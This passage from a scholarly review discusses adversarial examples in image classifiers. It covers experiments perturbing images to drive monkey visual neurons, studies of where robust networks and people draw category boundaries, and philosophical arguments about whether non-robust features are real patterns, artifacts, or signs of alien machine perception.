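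$$s_i(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\right|$$

The group averaged this over pictures and divided it by the ordinary variation in the site's responses, so they could compare neurons with network units.

To attack the neurons, the researchers first modeled them by fitting an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to their recorded responses. They computed perturbations on this model, showed the altered pictures to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each, and refitted the model with the new data. The attacks improved over six days, and the smallest perturbations had 2.7 times as much effect on the last day as on the second. The measured sensitivity is a lower bound, because a better model might yield more effective perturbations.

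The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in the last layers of a standard ResNet-50, as expected if monkeys' vision is robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. A perturbation with a length of 1, which is smaller than the change from turning one black pixel white, had a measurable effect. On average, a perturbation with a length of about 4 raised a site's response to its least preferred kind of picture to the level of its most preferred. At a length of 10, the altered pictures produced stronger responses than any natural category did, but they usually didn't look like the preferred category to people.

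Guo and colleagues find it puzzling that primates seem to perceive robustly with neurons that are not robust. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that this is puzzling only if a few neurons determine what the animal sees. If the brain identifies an object's category from the combined activity of many neurons, an attack can greatly change one neuron's activity without changing the perceived category. They add that robust parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

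This objection is sound about perception. The experiment used a separate perturbation for each site, so it does not show that one perturbation can disrupt many sites at once. But Lonnqvist and colleagues also assume that the altered pictures did not fool the monkey, which nobody tested. The results in humans with robust networks show that larger perturbations can change a person's final answer too.

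In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) then tried to control activity at several neural sites at once. They recorded about ten sites at a time in three monkeys, fitted a robust network to the responses overnight, and designed perturbations for the next day. They tried, for example, to raise one site's activity without changing the others, or to raise several in set proportions.

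Across four experiments with mixed targets, the activity moved in the intended direction by 2.7 times the sites' normal standard deviation, about two and a half times the size of the unintended change. The method also worked on sequences of picture crops that imitated natural eye movements. The effect was smaller and less precise than the model had predicted. The model also predicted that each picture would need its own perturbation.

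Most of these perturbations were nearly invisible. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different patterns of neural activity may produce the same perception, which would agree with the reply to the earlier study. But the researchers did not ask the monkeys what they saw, and ten sites are a tiny sample of the roughly ten million neurons in this area. Success at both tasks still shows that an adversarially trained network can predict which faint changes to a given picture the neurons will respond to.

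### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

When a perturbation from a robust network changes people's answers, people and the network must be sensitive to some of the same changes in an image. They could still place the boundary between two categories, such as duck and rabbit, differently. Three recent studies tested whether they do, using images near such boundaries.

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to steer an image generator that drew handwritten digits. One method aimed for a picture that one network classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. After excluding inattentive participants, the group had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 pictures. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. People disagreed about many of the pictures.

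People and networks find some of the same digits confusable, but the networks did not reliably predict which pictures people would disagree on. The researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the answers, −Σp log p, which is zero when everyone agrees and grows as the answers spread out. For one network, the correlation between the entropy of its answers and that of people's answers was 0.08. Further training on people's answers raised it to 0.74, so the network could represent human uncertainty but had not learned it from correct labels alone. The first correlation may be low partly because all the pictures were meant to confuse a network.

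Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, measured where the line falls. They generated 300 pictures from mixtures of the prompts "a duck" and "a rabbit", with a share α of rabbit, and fitted the answers with a curve:

$$P(\text{rabbit}\mid\alpha)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha-\alpha_0)}}$$

Here α₀ is the mixture at which the answers "duck" and "rabbit" are equally likely, and β is how sharply the answers switch. People's α₀ was close to an even mixture. Eight ordinary ImageNet classifiers switched to "rabbit" while the mixture still contained more duck, and most switched more sharply than people. Convolutional networks, transformers and a network modelled on the visual cortex behaved similarly. There was a similar but smaller gap between people and classifiers with elephants and rabbits.

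An even mixture of the two words does not define the correct boundary, because the mixture depends on how one text encoder represents them. The evidence of a mismatch is the gap between people and classifiers, which may come from the classifiers' training or from oddities in the generated pictures, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Networks also differ from people on ordinary distorted pictures. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), no family of models matched people's mistakes on blurred, filtered or low-contrast pictures as well as people matched one another's.

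None of this tests whether adversarial training helps. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested it with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of classes, A and B, they searched an image generator's inputs for a picture x that minimised

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

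This is low only when one classifier labels the picture A with high confidence and the other labels it B with high confidence. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. Sixty people then viewed some of the 1,008 resulting pictures for as long as they liked, chose between the two classes, and rated their confidence.

The four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target them. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85% to 87% of the time. Agreement with the classifiers stayed near 50% even when all ten viewers of a picture gave the same answer.

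The four classifiers had to average 50%, so that figure is less damning than it looks. Each picture set two of them against each other, and whatever a person answered, one was right and the other wrong. Only the individual scores could vary. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues suggests that a classifier with human-like categories would have scored about 86%, and the others less, but none of the four did noticeably better than the rest.

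Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer test because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen because robust networks disagree about them, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. But people largely agreed on the pictures, so they were not hopelessly ambiguous.

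The study did not compare robust networks with standard ones, so it does not show whether adversarial training brings a network's categories closer to human ones. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work by Tal Golan and colleagues, which used small pictures that robust and standard networks classified differently. People tended to agree with the robust network. Adversarial training therefore seems to help, but not enough to make a network's categories match human ones.

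A likely reason is that it controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs, here 4/255 per colour value. It does not directly control the answers in the large spaces between those photographs, where the generated pictures lie and where people still have definite opinions. Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy agreed with people no more often than the rest.

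## What the evidence implies about machine perception

Researchers have used largely the same experiments to argue that networks detect real patterns people miss, that networks see much as people do, and that machine vision is alien. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from different ideas of what counts as an error or as seeing.

### Vulnerability as a human phenomenon

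Ilyas and colleagues conclude that we should view adversarial examples as "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the labels, whether or not people notice it.
2. Attacks change patterns of this kind, as the relabelling experiments show.
3. The network's new answer looks like a mistake because the altered picture is close to the original by a measure of similarity that people chose.
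4. Adversarial examples therefore come from a mismatch between human similarity and the patterns in the data.

The first premise follows from the loss function. The second is true of many attacks, though not of adversarial bugs, and the group concedes that vulnerability can have other causes. The third is weaker. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes an experiment in which patterned glasses made a face-recognition network identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. The man's identity does not depend on how we measure similarity. Likewise, putting stickers on a stop sign does not make it a different sign, and editing a patient's scan does not change the patient's disease.

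In these cases, the answer is wrong because it doesn't match the object in front of the camera. The similarity measure, by contrast, lets researchers assume that the true label has stayed the same without checking every picture.

It is harder to say what a perturbed photograph depicts when nobody uses it as a record of anything. Buckner, a philosopher, argues that there is usually no fact about what such a picture "really" depicts. He compares it to the online argument over whether a photographed dress was blue or gold. Someone could settle that argument by looking at the real dress, but an artificial picture in the same colours has no true colour to discover.

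A CIFAR-10 picture counts as a cat because people called it one, so the network's task is to predict what people would call a picture. People still call an altered picture of a panda a panda, so "gibbon" is a wrong prediction, even though the training labels cover only unaltered photographs. Countless functions fit those labels but disagree about altered pictures, which helps to explain why training does not prevent the mistake.

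Buckner (2021, *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*) goes further and suggests that networks' answers on adversarial examples may be correct. He argues that the patterns are valid in natural data and that people may fail to use them only because human perception is less acute, which would not be a fault in the networks.

A pattern that is usually good evidence can mislead when someone has tampered with it. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but not when someone has put it in a vacuum chamber. Similarly, a faint texture is evidence for a cat because it normally appears with cats, but an attacker can add it to an image of something else. The network's answer may then be reasonable given its training data but still wrong.

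Buckner's point is stronger for unaltered images whose labels do not come from people. When a scan's label comes from a biopsy, a network can correctly classify a scan that every doctor misreads, perhaps by using a pattern that no doctor can see.

### What a network's internal states represent

Perhaps the network mislabels an adversarial example without misrepresenting it. Suppose a unit in the network responds to a faint texture that usually comes with cats, and an attack adds that texture to a picture of a dog. The unit misrepresents the picture if it represents "cat", but not if it represents the texture, because the texture is in the picture.

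According to one family of theories, what a state represents depends on its history. A state in a frog's brain, for example, represents flies because it helped the frog's ancestors by carrying information about flies. In a network, training takes the place of natural selection. But the texture and the cat were both present when training reinforced the unit, so it is hard to see how history alone could determine which one the unit represents. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* describes a general tension in such theories between giving a state one definite content and allowing it to be wrong.

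*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system's function depends more on its use than on its history. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained to predict the next word. A component's function is whatever it does to help the whole system do its job, even if the engineers don't know about it. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans did not know this, but on this account, forming the plates was still the minerals' function.

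On this view, a network that people use to name animals malfunctions when it labels a panda "gibbon", however it was trained. But the view doesn't fully settle which part malfunctions. The texture unit helps to name cats by detecting a texture, and it still detects that texture under attack, so it can work properly while the network as a whole fails. One could also say that the unit's function is to carry information about cats, in which case it fails too.

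*Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022) distinguishes states that fail to represent anything from states that represent something people cannot grasp. It gives adversarial examples as a case of the first kind, but notes that they may also be useful patterns or artifacts.

Regardless of the points above, the "human phenomenon" thesis matters for explaining a network's answers. Some methods favour explanations that look meaningful to people, but Ilyas and colleagues point out that if the network relies on patterns people cannot recognise, these explanations hide part of what it uses. They conclude that a network can be both robust and interpretable only if its training includes human assumptions about which patterns matter. Adversarial training supplies one such assumption, that small changes should not matter, but tests by Reznik and colleagues suggest that this is not enough to produce human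 categories.

### Informative artifacts

Buckner's main proposal is that a pattern can be an artifact, not just signal or noise. By "artifact" he means something systematic that arises when an instrument interacts with the world. A lens flare, for instance, gives real information about a light's position and brightness, but its shape depends on the lens as much as on the light.

He also gives an example from his own perception. On one cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees gave him visual migraines, which he had nowhere else in the country. The jagged shapes in his vision perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but nobody would call them a property of the forest.

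The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to +1 at x = 0, the sum of the first N waves is

$$S_N(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

Just after the jump, the sum rises to about 1.18 before it settles near 1. The bump appears with 5 waves and with 125, because adding waves only moves it closer to the jump. The bump shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In the published version of his argument, Buckner imagines such a bump in a heartbeat recording. It might help time the beats, but using its height to calibrate a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

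Neural networks do produce some artifacts. Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures because of how one design setting interacted with the data, and engineers learned to reduce the patterns once they knew the cause. Buckner thinks some non-robust features may be similar.

In the relabelling experiments, networks with other architectures also learned from the altered pictures, so the useful part of the perturbations cannot be an artifact of one network's weights. It could still be an artifact of cameras or file compression, or of a way of processing images that all these networks share. The interference that Gorton and Lewis blame for adversarial examples may be an example of such shared processing, since it depends on both the picture and how networks store features. A feature can therefore be both a predictive pattern and an artifact.

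### Which patterns to project to new cases

Buckner connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Every emerald examined so far has been both green and "grue", which Goodman defined as green before some future time t or blue after it. Yet we expect emeralds to stay green after t. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that past cases support applying them to new ones, but he could find no better reason for preferring "green" than that people have long used it.

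W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped our sense of which things are similar, and that similarities our ancestors could rely on are a reasonable place to start. Buckner notes that this supports trusting the patterns we notice but does not show that other patterns would be bad guides. Quine also expected mature sciences to stop relying on our inborn sense of similarity. Buckner's example is protein folding, where networks outperformed the older physical models. He speculates that they did so by using patterns that are spread along the whole molecule and too complicated for people to grasp.

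Photographs provide a concrete example of the riddle. If furriness and a faint texture both go with "cat" throughout the training set, the labels cannot determine which should decide the classification of an image that has only one of them. The artificial feature in Nakkiran's objection, which differs from furriness only on pixel grids that never occur, has almost exactly the same structure as grue.

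The two problems differ, however, because nobody can examine an emerald from after time t, whereas researchers can test a faint pattern on new kinds of picture. Non-robust features project well to fresh photographs from the same source, as the relabelling experiments showed, and badly to photographs that an attacker has altered. Whether they project to photographs from a different camera is a separate question. So it makes more sense to ask how far a pattern projects than whether it should be projected at all. A laboratory that uses one scanner and controls its own files can rely on patterns that would be dangerous in a car that has to recognise road signs, which anyone can deface.

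### Testing for artifacts

Buckner suggests several ways to tell artifacts from patterns that belong to the object. One is to sort non-robust features by type. He would keep the ensembles described by Goh, which add up many weak patterns, and discard contaminated features, which a cleaner feature can always replace without loss. However, Buckner calls the ensembles robust, while Goh gave them as examples of non-robust features. The ensembles may contain real evidence, but an attacker can still reverse them.

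Triangulation is another way to test whether a pattern is an artifact. Sociologists who do not fully trust any one method study the same question in several ways, and a pattern that many learning methods find is similarly less likely to be an artifact of any one of them. The evidence here is mixed, because adversarial examples transfer well between architectures but poorly between training methods. Agreement can also mislead, because methods that all learn from the same photographs will all pick up an artifact of the cameras.

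Buckner's remaining test is to intervene and see what changes. A drug that stops a migraine removes the jagged shapes but leaves the forest unchanged, so the shapes were never part of the forest. If changing one of the supposed patterns in a protein changed how the protein folded, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real.

To find the source of a faint pattern in photographs of cats, an experimenter would have to change the scene or the equipment. Editing the pixels would not reveal the source because it changes only the photograph. Painting out a cat's ears, for example, leaves them on the cat. If the pattern disappeared when the same cats were photographed with another camera, it probably came from the first camera. If it survived the change of camera but disappeared after the cats' fur was clipped, it probably came from the fur.

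These tests apply if "artifact" refers to a pattern's origin. People also use the word for anything unwanted that processing adds, and in that sense whether a pattern is an artifact depends on the purpose. The lens flares in a *Star Trek* film that Buckner mentions would not count, because the director wanted them. A pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artifact in either sense. Some birds, for example, have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see real markings on plumage that looks plain to us.

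### From shared mistakes to shared representations

Some perturbations designed to fool networks also push people's answers towards the intended class. A likely explanation is that networks and people respond to some of the same features. Some researchers go further and take this as evidence that networks represent objects much as people do.

Two systems can make the same mistakes without processing images in the same way, because relying on the same cue is enough. For instance, adversarial examples made for a neural network can also fool a decision tree, and a one-layer classifier shares many of a deep network's mistakes on digits. The neural recordings in monkeys are better evidence of similar representations, because a robust network predicted which faint changes would affect particular sites in the visual cortex.

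Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, mainly addresses the reverse mistake of inferring different abilities from different behaviour. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge under particular conditions. For example, babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

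A fair test can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee that grows up among people does not learn to speak, but that might only be because its vocal tract is unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to master a language.

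Firestone applies the same reasoning to adversarial examples. If people miss a perturbation because their eyes cannot resolve it, their immunity is weak evidence about how their brains recognise objects. Forcing a classifier to pick from a fixed list of labels can also create a false difference between it and people.

The limits of human eyesight probably explain only part of the gap between people and networks, since perturbations from a standard network barely affected people even when they were strong enough to see. Those perturbations may have contained more fine detail, which the eye would blur, than perturbations from a robust network, but blurring would explain much less of the gap than invisibility would.

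Viewing time and feedback are harder to classify. Ordinary perturbations seem to affect people less when they look for longer. If this is because of feedback in the brain, a network without feedback could model the first moments of seeing reasonably well but what follows poorly. Whether that is a difference in competence depends on whether we are comparing first impressions or final judgements.

Buckner warns in his 2021 article that people can define competence in different ways and then mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in facts. For example, Firestone treats blur as a limit of the eye that hides what the mind can do. But an eye that discards fine detail also stops the brain from relying on it. This may help make human vision reliable, in which case blur is part of human visual competence.

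*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) calls human vulnerability to adversarial examples a "myth". It argues that the images that mislead people are hard, ambiguous or illusory, and so are not truly adversarial. It concludes that networks and people must process images in substantially different ways, because only networks are known to be vulnerable.

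The warning against counting every illusion as an adversarial example is sensible, but the conclusion relies on an unequal search, because attackers can use a network's gradients but not a brain's. By Firestone's standard, a fair comparison would require attacking the network only with perturbations from systems quite unlike it. Mądry's adversarially trained network looked almost immune in such a test.

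### Senses in which machine vision could be alien

Calling machine perception "alien" can mean that networks are more or less sensitive than people to the same patterns, that they use different patterns, or that they process images in a fundamentally different way. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

The evidence best supports a difference in sensitivity between people and networks, since the perturbations that influenced people influenced networks more strongly. If they differed only in sensitivity, strengthening a perturbation made to fool a network should eventually make people see the class the network outputs. This is roughly what happens with robust networks, but not with standard ones.

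So standard networks must also use some patterns that people either do not use or use very differently. The relabelled images are good evidence of this, and the networks' preference for texture over shape supports it too. But how much networks differ from people in this way depends heavily on training. Firestone describes an experiment in which networks learned to rely on shape after researchers repainted the training pictures so that texture no longer predicted the label.

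People and networks could also agree on the relevant patterns but disagree about which combinations make something a cat. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* treats a class as the region of image space that contains every image the network accepts as a member. It attributes adversarial examples to these regions having far more dimensions than the corresponding human ones. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of images in the region. If a network's "cat" region allowed ten distinguishable steps in each of 100 extra directions, it would contain 10¹⁰⁰ images for every one that people accept.

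By this measure, even highly robust networks are exponentially misaligned with people. The most robust ones showed signs of alignment only for the classes whose regions had the fewest dimensions. This fits the finding that robust networks place the boundaries between categories differently from people. Part of the mismatch may come from the task, since an ordinary classifier has no way to answer "none of these". Even so, a network that classifies so many meaningless images as cats has a very different category of "cat" from ours.

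Adversarial examples are weak evidence that networks process images in a fundamentally different way from people. Examples made to fool one network can transfer poorly to another of the same design that was trained differently, so two systems can have different weaknesses without processing images in fundamentally different ways.

Other tests compare human and machine perception more directly. One group found that people recognise a cropped picture almost perfectly until the crop reaches a critical size, then suddenly fail, while networks get worse gradually. The group took this as a fundamental difference, but it had chosen the crops by testing people. When other researchers chose crops using a network, the network also failed suddenly. Firestone considers judgements of "same" and "different" a better candidate for a fundamental difference. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near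 chance when they had to decide whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing reliable from a million. These results apply only to the networks tested, and the tests did not involve adversarial perturbations.

Strange pictures can also make a network's processing look more alien than it is. Engineers sometimes search for the image that most strongly activates one unit in a network, and the results include creatures that look part pig and part snail. Buckner points out that the same method produces similar hybrids when researchers apply it to a neuron in a living monkey. He attributes some unfair comparisons between networks and people to "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging by an exaggerated standard of human ability. It is a similar mistake to compare how a network handles the worst case an attacker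 has found with how a person sees ordinary images.

### What attacks on many networks select

The human experiments reveal less about adversarial bugs than they may seem to, because of how researchers choose the perturbations. This is an inference from several studies, and no single experiment has tested it.

Suppose that the best direction for attacking network k is s + q_k, where s is a part common to all the networks and q_k is a quirk of that one. An attack on K networks at once roughly follows the average:

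$$\bar g = s+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k$$

If the networks' quirks are unrelated and equally strong, averaging over K networks shrinks them in proportion to 1/√K, while the common part, s, stays the same. If each quirk is three times as long as s, the common part accounts for 10% of the perturbation's squared length with one network, 53% with ten, and 92% with 100.

The ten-network attack in the brief-viewing experiment selected in this way, and Nakkiran's attack did the opposite. Adversarial training probably selects differently from both, since a robust network no longer responds to most of the small changes that would exploit a bug.

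*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) provides direct evidence for the averaging step. It averaged perturbations that different networks had produced for the same image, and shapes that people could recognise emerged from the noise, including a frog. This does not by itself show that the shapes fool each network, but the recognisable parts also made much stronger attacks than the rest of the perturbation, even though they covered less of the picture and had a smaller total magnitude. The paper adds that other factors may also contribute. Firestone noticed the same tendency across several studies, in which attacks that had to fool many systems or work under many conditions also seemed to affect people more.

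The human results therefore describe a selected group of perturbations. People's responses to them are evidence that some patterns shared by networks also matter to people. The results cannot establish what share of ordinary attacks exploit useful features, because the selection has already removed many that do not. An ordinary perturbation that people ignore is not necessarily a bug, because it may change a useful pattern that is too faint for them to notice or that they do not use.

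Averaging across networks does not remove the artifacts they share, and networks that learn from the same photographs in the same way can share artifacts as well as useful features. Images that networks agree on also may not influence people, as Dujmović and colleagues found with fooling images that nearly all their networks labelled the same way.

Showing people the perturbations from Nakkiran's attack would test part of the inference, which predicts that they would have no effect. Finding no effect would still not show whether people have adversarial bugs of their own. A quirk of one person's brain would not appear in any network, so finding it would require an attack fitted to that brain. The attacks on monkey neurons come closest to this, but they relied on adversarially trained networks and so would tend to miss any quirk those networks lacked.
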